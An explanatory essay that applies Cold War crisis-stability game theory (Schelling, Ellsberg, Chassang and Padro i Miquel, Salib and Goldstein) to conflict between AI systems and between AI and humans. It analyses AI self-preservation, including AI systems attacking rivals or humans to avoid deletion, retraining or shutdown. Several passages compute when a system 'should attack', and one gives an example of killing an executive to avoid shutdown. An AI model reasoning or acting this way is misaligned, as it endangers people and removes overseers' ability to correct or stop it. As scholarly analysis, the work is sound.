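# Crisis stability and first-strike incentives between AI systems

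## What crisis stability means and who the parties are

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side of a rivalry expects to do better by attacking first, even when tension is high. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Its best-known illustration comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but they may still shoot each other. The burglar may suspect that the householder is about to fire, or that the householder suspects him of being about to fire, and so on. At every level of suspicion, firing first looks like self-defence. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. Each side fears that the other will attack out of fear, which gives both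 a reason to attack.

Each man's payoff is *Peace* if neither attacks, *First* if he alone attacks, *Struck* if only the other attacks, and *Both* if both attack. For householder and burglar alike, Peace beats First, so neither has any basic reason to shoot. But Both beats Struck, so someone who is certain the other will shoot would rather shoot too. The difference between First and Struck is the *first-strike advantage*. It adds to the fear, because if it made no difference who fired first, a nervous man could wait and see. The *critical risk* is the probability of an attack by the other side above which attacking is better than waiting. Whether such fears really build on one another between two calculating players is a separate question, which Schelling had to construct a model to settle.

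The parties in the story don't need to hate each other. Schelling observed that two business partners face the same payoffs if each is a little tempted to run off with the joint assets and a little suspicious that the other is tempted too.

### Neighbouring terms

Deterrence is a broader idea than crisis stability. To deter a rival is to persuade it that some action is against its own interest, usually by a threat, but a frightening threat doesn't necessarily make a crisis safer. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction deters only if it comes with an unspoken promise not to destroy a rival that behaves. If one side is too able to launch a surprise attack, that promise becomes less believable, and its rival may strike first to avoid losing its weapons.

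A *first strike* is the opening attack, and a *second strike* is the victim's reply with whatever survives. A party has a *secure second strike* if it can do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing the attacker's best first strike. When both parties have one, striking first stops looking attractive, and each has less reason to fear the other.

A party may strike first for either of two reasons. A *preemptive* attack comes from the belief that the other side is about to attack. A *preventive* attack comes from the expectation that the other side will be stronger later, which makes war now seem better than war later. Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) recounts how American officials feared a Soviet preventive war early in the Cold War. In November 1950 the CIA suggested that Moscow might provoke a war when its relative strength peaked,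 around 1952. The United States had ruled out preventive war, but preemption was a key feature of its war plans by the early 1950s. According to James Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), Soviet planning in the 1960s consisted entirely of preempting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that the Americans meant to preempt.

*Arms-race stability* holds when neither side has a reason to enlarge its forces out of fear that the other would gain by striking first in a crisis. *Strategic stability* usually means crisis stability and arms-race stability together. Acton argues that they are one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, or build more weapons over years. In 1978, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines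 came unusually close to its east coast. These timescales may overlap for software, since an AI system that copies itself onto more computers is enlarging its forces and might finish in hours.

Acton's definition of crisis stability is narrower than the one given above. He calls a crisis unstable only if someone feels tempted to strike *out of fear* that the other side is about to. The wider definition counts any expected gain from going first, which suits AI systems better because one of them might gain from striking a rival it does not fear. Acton also warns against inferring stability from the hardware. Missile accuracy and silo hardness are easy to put into equations, but panic, bad advice and misperception are not, and Cold War models mostly left them out.

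### Where the idea came from

The idea of crisis stability developed gradually. Gerson's chapter starts with two books from 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and that the ability to retaliate in kind would prevent war. William Borden expected air bases to attack each other, and thought a side could win by destroying the enemy's bombers on the ground. Strategists now call the kind of attack Borden described *counterforce*, because it targets the other side's means of striking back. An attack on things the other side values, such as its cities, is *countervalue*.

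Borden's worry became concrete a few years later in a study of American bomber bases that Albert Wohlstetter led at RAND, a research corporation that worked for the US Air Force. The Air Force planned to move its bombers to Europe in a crisis, within Soviet reach, and park them close together beside their fuel. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent overseas. By 1953 the United States had nearly ten times as many atomic weapons as the Soviet Union, but this did nothing to solve the problem, because deterrence depended on the weapons that would survive an attack, and few would. Until the Air Force could protect its bombers, the stopgap was to launch them at the first good sign of a Soviet attack, which made any false alarm dangerous.

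RAND published Schelling's paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* in the spring of 1958, and it was reprinted as the burglar chapter of his book. That autumn, five Western and five Eastern states met in Geneva to discuss safeguards against surprise attack. Wohlstetter advised the American delegation, and a draft of his essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* circulated among the Western experts. The essay attacked the common belief that two nuclear powers had already reached a safe stalemate. The conference produced no agreement. According to a State Department record, the American delegate William Foster later denied that it had been futile, citing what the West had learned about Soviet military thinking.

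The word "stability" came into use in these same years, at first without "crisis" or "strategic" in front of it. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalled that it came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance and an unstable one falls apart. The word also has roots in economics, Schelling's own discipline. The historian Benjamin Wilson, whose work Francis J. Gavin discusses in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), found that early strategists took different meanings of the word from their different disciplines. In the late 1940s Schelling had built Keynesian models of national income, in which spending raises income and income raises spending, to study whether this loop settles down or runs away after a shock. In his 1958 paper he asked the same question about fear and borrowed the Keynesian word "multiplier". Usage still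 varied. In 1956 C. W. Sherwin, whose article on securing peace through military technology Schelling admired, had reserved "truly stable" for a state in which one's own cities and forces are safe and the enemy's are not, which is close to the reverse of what Schelling meant.

Gavin doubts that this line of thought rests on good history. He thinks that attacks with no political quarrel behind them are extremely rare, and that Schelling's generation misread both Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of war in 1914. Acton fairly replies that Schelling never called fear of attack the main cause of war. Schelling claimed that if relations are already badly strained, fear of a first strike may be what breaks them. The same holds for AI systems, whose quarrel would also need some other cause.

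### Four pairings

Writers describe four different conflicts involving AI in terms of first strikes, and applying a conclusion about one of them to the others requires an argument.

The main case is *AI system against AI system*. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein study it in a draft that asks whether the future will hold one superintelligence or several. In their model, the leading system attacks its rivals as soon as it can, and the rivals race to finish a defence. Humans are mostly bystanders, but the outcome matters greatly to them. Suppose that one AI system in ten shares human values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. If many coexist, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer a world with many systems, but they warn that long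 wars between them could make humanity a civilian casualty, so the preference depends on the prospects for peace.

The *AI system against humans* pairing is asymmetric. Humans can switch the system off or retrain it, the system may be able to copy itself beyond their reach, and the two sides may care about very different things. Goldstein has elsewhere treated this case as bargaining under the threat of war.

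When *states race to build AI*, the parties are governments. One might attack by sabotaging a rival's data centres or firing a missile at them. The motive is mostly preventive, since each government fears what the other will be able to do once its AI is better.

The last pairing is *states whose nuclear forces are affected by AI*, for instance through automated early warning or better tracking of missile submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to automate in dangerous ways. That debate is about human leaders and their missiles, not conflict between AI systems.

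The literature on rivalry between people or states is older and much larger than the literature on rivalry between AI systems, so arguments about AI systems often draw on it. Each borrowed argument requires checking whether AI systems resemble people or states in the ways that matter to the argument.

### What counts as an attack, and as a party

An attack between AI systems is any act meant to permanently stop the other party from pursuing its goals. The most obvious form is deletion, in which the attacker erases every copy of its rival, including stored files that someone could use to restart it. Seizing the computers the rival runs on would also work, as might persuading the company that operates the rival to shut it down. Another form, forced retraining, has no good nuclear counterpart. The retrained rival still runs, perhaps as capably as before, but it pursues different goals. For a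 party that cares about its goals rather than its own continuation, this is as complete a defeat as deletion.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack by its result, as an action that permanently disempowers the other side unless that side has mounted a defence. Defining an attack by its aim includes failed attempts, which matter in a crisis because the side that survives one knows its rival was willing to try. Acts that only slow a rival down, such as stealing some of its computing time, are not attacks under either definition.

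Counting the parties is harder than it was in the Cold War because AI systems are easy to duplicate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that one expensive training run can support millions of running copies. They also distinguish two ways AI systems can fail to cooperate: *miscoordination*, when the systems have the same goal, and *conflict*, when their goals differ. This distinction suggests counting all the copies of a model that share goals and act together as one party, an *AI system*.

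Both halves of the definition matter. Two copies of one model may be negotiating for rival companies, and if each really does pursue its client's interest, they are two parties even though they are identical. The same goes for copies that each want to keep themselves running. They would describe their goal in the same words, but each wants a different copy to survive, so they compete when computers are scarce. Copies that do share a goal may still fail to act together if they cannot communicate, and one of them might then launch an attack that the rest would have advised against. The rival under attack could not easily tell that the copy had acted alone. Governments have a milder version of this problem. Schelling stressed that a decision made in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, and that a subordinate with delegated authority will not necessarily choose as the president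 would have. Identical copies might be more predictable than a cabinet, but they might also all make the same mistake at once.

### Three assumptions about the parties

Crisis stability becomes a live question between two AI systems only if three things are true of them.

The parties need *conflicting lasting goals*. An attacker bears the downsides now and gets the benefits later, so a system whose goals end with its current task has little reason to attack. Systems whose goals do not conflict have nothing to fight over.

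The parties must be capable of *strategic reasoning*, meaning that each can work out what the other is likely to do and what the other expects of it. Without this there could be accidents and collisions, but no spiral in which each side reacts to what it thinks the other is thinking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include a version of this ability in their definition of the systems they study, along with a drive to gain power.

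The parties also need *comparable power*. They need not be equal, but each must be able to do the other serious harm, so that each has something to fear. If one system is so far ahead that its rival can neither hurt it nor defend itself, the leader has nothing to fear and can choose whether to conquer its rival or spare it.

No one has shown that any current system meets all three conditions against a rival AI. Strategic reasoning is probably the closest to being met, since current models can already reason about what another party believes and wants. In some experiments models have acted to preserve themselves or their goals. This is relevant to the first condition, but resisting one's own developer is not the same as having a lasting conflict with another AI system. Comparable power looks the furthest off, because today's models run on computers that companies own and can switch off.

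## How the fear of being attacked can cause an attack

In chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling tried to build a model in which fear alone leads two people to shoot even though both calculate correctly, as it seems to in the burglar story. His result was more reassuring than the story, but it depends on an assumption about what the two sides know. Later work shows that loosening this assumption slightly brings back much of the danger.

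### Schelling's model

His first attempt follows the story literally. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar prefers to shoot, P₂ the chance that he believes the householder prefers to shoot, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder believes the burglar prefers to shoot, and so on. The chance that the burglar shoots is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which is the chance that at least one of these reasons leads him to shoot.

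Schelling rejected this formula because no rule generates the series. P₄ doesn't follow from the three numbers before it, so the householder has to guess each one separately until he runs out of time or stamina. A useful model would start from a few numbers and work out each man's expectations from the other's.

So he set up a game with these payoffs, which are the same for both sides:

| | The rival waits | The rival attacks |
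|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 1 (Peace) | −0.5 (Struck) |
| **This side attacks** | 0.5 (First) | 0 (Both) |

Schelling added two rules of behaviour. If both sides can see that peace is the best outcome for both, they wait. But each side also has some fixed chance of attacking when it should not, which we can call its *basic risk*. Schelling left the cause open: the side might be irrational, someone might launch by mistake, or the table might be wrong and the side might really prefer war. Each side knows both basic risks, and knows that the other knows them.

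Suppose each side has a basic 0.2 risk of attacking. A side that attacks gets 0.5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.4. A side that waits gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so waiting is better. (Schelling's table has 0.64 here because he also averages in the chance that the waiting side attacks by mistake.) Each side can do this calculation for the other, so each knows that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 0.2.

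If the basic risk is 0.8 on each side, attacking is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth −0.2, so both sides attack at once and end up with 0. Attacking and waiting are worth the same when the basic risk is 1 − First, which is 0.5 with these numbers.

The two risks don't have to be equal. Suppose one side has a basic risk of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The safer side attacks in self-defence. The more dangerous side would have preferred to wait, but it expects this attack, so it attacks too. Both sides therefore attack if the larger risk is over the limit, however small the other is. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, describe a similar effect when one state can destroy most of the other's nuclear weapons. If a war is coming because the stronger state has a reason to strike, the weaker state would rather launch its weapons before it loses them. The stronger state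 expects this, which gives it another reason to strike.

So Schelling didn't find his "multiplier" here. Below the limit, fear adds nothing to the basic risk. Above the limit, it makes war certain.

He got the same result when he let the sides take turns, with each turn standing for one round of "he thinks I think". On the last turn, the side to move has no later attack to fear, so it attacks only by mistake. The side that moves just before knows this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. So either the first side to move attacks immediately, or neither side attacks on purpose. The length of the game does matter if each turn carries its own chance of a mistake. If that chance is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one mistake passes 0.5 after about 700 turns. Two governments might never make 700 such decisions in a crisis, but two AI systems could make that many quickly.

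A long footnote in the chapter shows that being able to surprise a rival can leave a side worse off. Suppose the rival's basic risk is 0.6, a little over the limit. Attacking is worth 0.2 to the threatened side and waiting is worth 0.1, so it attacks. The rival expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. If both sides knew that the threatened side could not surprise its rival, its attack would be worth 0, so it would wait and expect 0.1. Schelling concluded that such a side should reduce its ability to surprise the rival where the rival can see it, or even pay to improve the rival's alarm.

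### The critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, gave this break-even point a more general form in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called it the critical risk and applied it to a Soviet Union that feared an American strike.

To calculate it, let p be the chance that the rival attacks. The two choices are worth:

- Waiting: (1 − p) × Peace + p × Struck
- Attacking: (1 − p) × First + p × Both

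They are equal when p is

**critical risk = (Peace − First) ÷ [(Peace − First) + (Both − Struck)]**

A side loses Peace − First if it attacks a rival that would have held off, and Both − Struck if it waits and the rival attacks. Schelling compared the same two losses in his footnote, calling them the costs of erroneously attacking and of erroneously failing to attack. His numbers give 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the limit he found.

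Ellsberg's formula is simpler because he assumed that a side that strikes gets First whatever the rival does. The critical risk is then (Peace − First) ÷ (Peace − Struck), which is one third on Schelling's numbers. The four-payoff version gives a different result because it does not assume that a side gains as much from surprise when its rival's attack is already on its way. That makes it better for AI systems that might attack simultaneously.

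Suppose an AI system's rival could find and delete every copy of it. If Peace stays at 1, First at 0.5 and Both at 0, but Struck falls to −4.5, the critical risk is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.5) = 0.1. The system should then attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that its rival will, even though it gains no more from a successful attack than the householder did. If instead it had backups that let it fight on almost as well after a strike, Struck might be −0.05, and the critical risk would be about 0.91.

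A side may strongly prefer peace to a successful attack and still have a low critical risk if being struck would be much worse than striking first. Ellsberg warned that a Soviet Union with a low critical risk might rationally attack in response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces. He recommended protecting American weapons in ways that did little to strengthen an American first strike, such as putting missiles on submarines.

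His main example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-to-launch missiles in Europe. The missiles would slightly reduce what Moscow could gain by striking first, but they would be most useful to the United States if it fired first. They would make an American first strike much more damaging, which would lower the Soviet critical risk, and more attractive to Washington, which would lower the American one. Seeing this, Moscow would think an American strike more likely.

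The critical risk doesn't explain where the fear comes from, though. Barry O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990) points out that Ellsberg's analysis is decision theory rather than game theory, since it takes the probability of an enemy attack as given. A game has to derive that probability from the situation of both players. O'Neill credits Schelling's model with being the first published game of any substance about international strategy. He also notes the irony that, although people often complain that game theory assumes everyone is rational, each side in this game worries that the other will attack irrationally.

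### Fear that grows by degrees

Fear seems to build up gradually in real crises. Schelling's model of two calculating players can't reproduce this, because a player who always makes the best choice will either attack or wait. A model can produce a gradual build-up only if each side's chance of attacking rises with the other's.

Schelling described two ways this could happen. One is nervousness. The householder's fright makes him more likely to shoot by accident, the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened, and so on. Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 5 percent plus some fraction of the chance he sees in the other. If the fraction is a half, both settle at 10 percent. If it is nine tenths, both settle at 50 percent. If it is one or more, the fear keeps growing until somebody shoots. This is the multiplier Schelling had been looking for, but he thought a theory of this kind was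 "physiological rather than intellectual".

Another way is for a group to decide by vote. Its members may have different values and so different thresholds for attacking. If the result also depends on chance, such as who is absent that day, the probability of a majority for attack rises smoothly with the danger, even though each member can be perfectly rational. (He also found a third way, through imperfect warning systems that each side adjusts as its fear grows.) O'Neill describes a later model by Barry Nalebuff in which each government's chance of striking depends on how likely it thinks the other is to strike. An event in a crisis raises these beliefs until they settle at a new level.

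Do AI systems behave like the nervous man, like the voting group, or like neither?

A player can be nervous in this sense without having emotions, as long as a more threatening situation makes it somewhat more likely to attack. Language models compute a probability for each possible next word and usually draw one at random, so the same situation may lead to different decisions on different occasions. A more alarming description of the rival could change how often the model decides to attack. Schelling doubted that a rational player would take another look at the burglar and readjust his roulette wheel, but a model that samples its outputs has something like a roulette wheel built in. A system can reduce this effect, for instance by considering a decision many times and choosing the most common answer, so a carefully run AI system may be less nervous than a single sampled output would suggest.

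A large number of voting copies of a model can behave differently from Schelling's small group. Suppose 1,001 copies vote independently and each has a 45 percent chance of voting to attack. A majority will vote to attack less than once in a thousand votes. If each copy's chance is 55 percent, a majority for attack is almost certain. The chance factors that made the small group unpredictable average out, so the copies together behave like Schelling's single calculating player and switch abruptly from waiting to attacking. This assumes that the copies make independent mistakes, and copies of one model probably don't. If they all misread the same report in the same way, a thousand votes add little information to the first, and the rival again faces a risk of attack that rises gradually.

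The risk of an attack would be higher if any copy could attack without a vote. For example, if each of 700 copies independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching an attack, there is about an even chance that at least one will.

Hidden goals are a reason for the basic risk to exist, whereas the other two features make fear grow. Schelling allowed for the chance that a side "really" prefers to attack. One AI system may be unable to rule this out about another, because training could have given the other system goals that don't show in its behaviour. Hidden goals are probably the most important of the three features, because they undermine the assumption that both sides know the basic risk.

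### If the sides do not share what they know

Peace in these models depends a great deal on shared knowledge. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though both sides have a first-strike advantage, and identified general conditions that guarantee this stability. He concluded that the usual reasoning about crisis stability focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors. O'Neill notes that the players in Powell's game have complete information.

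Schelling's game of alternating turns shows how such stability is possible. If the basic risk is zero and both sides prefer Peace to First, the last side to move has no reason to attack. The side before it therefore has nothing to fear, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. This holds even if being struck would be a catastrophe. An argument that two AI systems are in an unstable crisis therefore has to show both that each could delete the other and why either would expect the other to do so.

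Uncertainty about the basic risk could supply such a reason, but not every kind does. If a system thinks its rival's basic risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, it can act as if the risk were 0.3. But it can't average away uncertainty about what the rival believes.

With Schelling's payoffs and a limit of 0.5, suppose that systems A and B each have a basic risk of only 0.1. A knows both numbers, but B has had to estimate A's risk from the outside, and A thinks there is an even chance that B's estimate came out above 0.5. If it did, B will attack in self-defence; otherwise B will still attack with probability 0.1. From A's point of view, the chance of an attack is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is above the limit, so A should strike first. A is rational, has made no mistake, and knows that B has peaceful intentions. Fear of the other side's fear had no effect in Schelling's model, but here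 it is enough to start a war.

In this example A has serious doubts about B's estimate. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) showed that much smaller doubts can be enough to cause an attack. In its model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to stay peaceful or attack. Mutual attack is always an equilibrium, since neither group wants to be the only one that waits. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace is also an equilibrium as long as Peace is at least as good as First, however bad it is to be struck. Schelling's rule that both sides choose peace when they can see it is best for both assumes that they pick the better equilibrium.

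Suppose each group has its own estimate of what peace is worth, with a small independent error. Peace is occasionally worth so little that a group would attack even a rival that was sure to stay peaceful. A group whose estimate is just above that point would prefer to wait, but it attacks too because its rival's estimate may be just below that point. A group with a slightly higher estimate then has to worry about a rival in that position. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate, until it reaches a group that would still wait despite roughly even odds that its rival has a lower estimate and will attack.

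Between two similar sides, peace survives only if the critical risk is above 0.5. Chassang and Padro i Miquel give an equivalent condition, Peace − First > Both − Struck. The condition still applies as the errors shrink towards zero. With Schelling's numbers, both sides of the inequality equal 0.5, so his example is exactly at the threshold.

When the two sides have different payoffs, the condition is that the product of their (Peace − First) differences must exceed the product of their (Both − Struck) differences. If each side prefers peace to a successful attack, this means that peace survives when their two critical risks add up to more than 1. Ellsberg had suggested in a footnote, without developing the point, that the interaction of fears matters most when both critical risks are low, and the rule supports this.

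In Schelling's model, two AI systems that could each delete the other, with critical risks of 0.1, would be safe if the basic risk were 0.02. With slightly different private estimates, the same systems attack. This is the best answer so far to Schelling's original question, because it shows that small differences in what two rational parties have seen can be enough to make them attack out of fear of each other, without nervousness or a vote.

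In this simplified model, the two groups can't talk to each other or inspect each other's plans, and they are uncertain about the value of peace rather than each other's goals. Two systems built on the same AI model might be in a better position than two human groups, because each could estimate how the other reads a situation from its own reading. But that wouldn't tell it what instructions or information the other had received, and the results suggest that even a small gap of that sort can matter.

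### What changes when fear counts

Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the temptation to attack a peaceful rival the *predatory* motive, and the wish to avoid being the only side that waits the *preemptive* motive. Only the predatory motive matters when both sides know exactly what peace is worth, but both motives matter when their estimates differ, which changes several familiar conclusions.

With full knowledge, more weapons on both sides always help to keep the peace, because they lower the payoff of even a successful attack. With private estimates, they may do the opposite. Suppose that new weapons lower First from 0.5 to 0.3, Both from 0 to −0.3, and Struck from −0.5 to −1.5, while Peace stays at 1. Attacking a peaceful rival is now less tempting, but Both − Struck has risen from 0.5 to 1.2. The critical risk has therefore fallen from 0.5 to about 0.37, and peace no longer survives. In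 their model, peace is most secure when weapons are destructive enough to leave attacker and victim equally ruined, while intermediate weapons may undermine it. They offer this as a reason why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles fuel civil wars. A cyberattack that cripples whoever is hit first but leaves the attacker intact would be more like the rifles than the nuclear weapons.

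Inequality may also help. If one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it loses little by being struck first, and the weaker side gains little by joining in a war it will lose anyway, so neither has much reason to preempt. Kroenig and Trager's weaker state has a strong reason to launch early because, unlike a hopelessly outmatched one, it still has weapons worth using before it loses them. For inequality to help, Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that the weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to make an unprovoked attack unattractive. An AI system with a modest lead over its rival might therefore be in a more dangerous position than one with an enormous lead, provided that the rival can still hurt it.

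The third case is outside intervention. When the two sides have full knowledge, peacekeepers who arrive late make war more likely, because they cut short the long conflict that would have punished the attacker. When the sides have only private estimates, late peacekeepers may make war less likely, because they also rescue the victim. This works best if the victim would otherwise fall further and further behind. An AI system that seizes its rival's computers and uses them to seize more would create this kind of conflict, so a human authority that could reliably restore the victim, even after a delay, might calm both sides.

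This reasoning applies only if fear makes a side more aggressive, and sometimes it has the opposite effect. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) uses a bargaining game to distinguish the two cases. If a side loses little by fighting and gains a large advantage by moving first, a more aggressive rival makes it more aggressive too. Otherwise, a more aggressive rival makes it more likely to back down. In the formula for the critical risk, backing down makes sense when Both is worse than Struck, because being attacked is then better than fighting, even if the attack is certain. An AI system could be in this position if it mainly wanted some resource to remain intact and expected a war to destroy that resource.

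Ellsberg considered deliberately creating a situation in which the Soviet Union would prefer being struck to striking first. The United States might threaten annihilation if the Soviet Union struck first, but plan a limited war that spared Soviet cities if war began in any other way.

A side may have reasons to keep some of its rival's fear alive, although all these models treat that fear as something it would like to reduce. *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First* (Wagner 1991) models Cold War plans for attacking the enemy's weapons. In its models, a state makes such plans to convince the enemy that it might attack as a last resort, even though it could never do so with confidence. A state that proved it would never strike would give up this leverage. An AI system able to prove its peaceful intentions to a rival might hesitate to do so for the same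 reason.

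## Whether striking first would pay even without fear

Schelling's householder would rather see the burglar leave quietly than shoot him. An AI system might not have that preference about a rival. If destroying the rival would leave the system with twice as many computers and no opposition, it might attack even a rival it knew to be harmless.

Game theorists treat these as two different games. In a *trust game* (also called a stag hunt or assurance game), Peace is better than First, and Both is better than Struck. Each side does best to answer peace with peace and attack with attack, so only fear can start a war. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, Both is still better than Struck, but First is better than Peace. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so two calculating sides will both attack, although both would have preferred Peace.

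A side that can prove its peaceful intentions removes its rival's reason to attack in a trust game. This doesn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival does better by attacking even when it has nothing to fear.

### The argument for a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and misaligned AI systems (those with goals that humans don't want) would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma by default. They treat humanity as one player and the AI, with all its copies, as the other. They assume that the AI is too strong for humans to control reliably, but not strong enough to defeat them without risk.

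The argument starts with a company that owns its AI system and wants all the value the system can produce. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, a replacement with an 80 percent overlap would be worth much more, so the company has a strong reason to shut down or retrain the old system. The law allows this, and if the system resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company.

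The AI can't pursue its goals after it is deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to attack first. Even without fearing this, it would have a reason to attack, because humans use resources that it could put toward its own goals. Similarly, a misaligned AI occupies computers that the company could give to a better one.

Each player can *attack* or *ignore* the other. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker would try to disempower the other permanently, because a partial attack invites a counterattack. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would then face a much larger group of angry humans.

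They make four assumptions about the payoffs. A successful attacker gains resources that the victim would have used. Attacks are costly, because they use up resources, cause collateral damage and may provoke a counterattack. Offence has the edge, so it is better to attack than to be attacked. And a mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack does. The numbers they choose are the same for both players:

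| | The other side ignores | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This side ignores** | 3,000 (Peace) | 0 (Struck) |
| **This side attacks** | 5,000 (First) | 1,000 (Both) |

A player gets 1,000 more by attacking than by holding back if the other side attacks, and 2,000 more if it doesn't. Reassurance therefore makes things worse here, because attacking gains twice as much against a rival known to be peaceful. Both players attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

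The law protects only the humans, so it can't do much to deter the AI. An AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose from a legal penalty. The law also makes a human attack more likely than it should be, because a company that shuts down its AI keeps the benefit while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone who might have helped the company.

### How much depends on the numbers

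Salib and Goldstein say that the exact payoffs don't matter, only their order. If First were 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. But their four assumptions don't determine that order. If First were 2,500, the game would be a trust game, even though an attacker would still gain resources, attacks would still be costly, offence would still have the edge, and a mutual attack would still destroy more than a one-sided one.

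The missing premise is about how much a war destroys. In the paper's example, the world is worth 6,000 in peace, which the players split equally. A one-sided attack destroys 1,000 and leaves the attacker with the rest. With an equal split, the attacker gains as long as the war destroys less than half of the total. If the split were unequal, the poorer side could gain from much more destructive wars. A player with a tenth of the total would gain by attacking even if the war destroyed 80 percent, provided that it was sure to win and keep what remained.

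Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a trust game might fit instead, or a game of *chicken*, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both and a side that is certain of being attacked would rather give way. They use the prisoner's dilemma because it describes many lawless situations, including ones between humans, and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. The second reason justifies testing a remedy on the prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI systems will be in one. Their remedy, legal rights that let AI systems trade with humans, raises Peace above First, and they describe the result as a stag hunt.

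Others prefer the trust game from the start. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a proposal to model humans and AI this way, on the view that each side would gain more from cooperation than from dominance. It also lists three gaps today: developers can't read their systems' goals, the systems have no reason to believe that humans are looking out for their welfare, and the systems have no way to deal with humans who betray their trust. The first two gaps could ruin a trust game, but closing them would do little good in a prisoner's dilemma.

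### How retaliation can change the game

Salib and Goldstein's payoff of 5,000 for attacking already allows for some risk of a counterattack, but the risk is small enough that attacking still has a much higher payoff than peace. Suppose instead that the victim has a way to strike back that the first attack can't reach.

The critical risk shows the effect. With First at 5,000 there is no critical risk, because attacking is better at every probability. (The formula gives 2, which isn't a probability.) It appears once retaliation pushes First below 3,000:

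| First | Struck | Critical risk | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | none | prisoner's dilemma |
| 2,500 | 0 | 1/3 | trust game |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2/3 | trust game |
| 2,500 or 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | trust game |

In the last row, being struck first is no worse than a mutual attack. A side in that position should therefore wait unless it is certain its rival will attack, and even then attacking gains it nothing.

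Even uncertain retaliation can be enough. Suppose it leaves the attacker with nothing when it works and has no effect when it fails. First is then 5,000 times the chance that retaliation fails, or 2,500 if that chance is 50 percent. Any chance of retaliation above 40 percent brings First below 3,000 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about a global "kill switch" for dangerous AI, which would keep the losses from conflict high even if it were imperfect.

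A trust game isn't necessarily safe. When sides have slightly different private estimates of what peace is worth, Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition requires a critical risk above one half. The game with First at 2,500 fails this test. To pass, First must be below 2,000, which requires a chance of retaliation above 60 percent. Between 40 and 60 percent, the threat of retaliation removes the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, but doesn't reduce the fear of being attacked enough to meet the condition.

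Both sides also need the ability to retaliate. If only system A has it, system B no longer gains by attacking a peaceful A, and A has less to fear from being struck. But B still can't hurt A after a successful first strike, so A still gets 5,000 by striking first, and it attacks. B would have been content with peace, but it expects A's attack and attacks too, because 1,000 is better than 0.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect of retaliation as a threshold. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of launching it. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

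**(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

If launching itself causes the attacker no loss and D is 100, the prize must exceed about 11 to justify striking first when π is 0.9, 100 when π is 0.5, and 900 when π is 0.1. A secure second strike makes π very small, so hardly any prize is large enough.

The paper contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as humans across the board. In that race, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate, and holding back doesn't make a global catastrophe any less likely, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't discourage anyone from racing. The same could happen between AI systems. If one system expects a third party to start a ruinous war no matter what the system does, the prospect of that war gives it no reason to hold back.

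### Attacking to avoid being switched off

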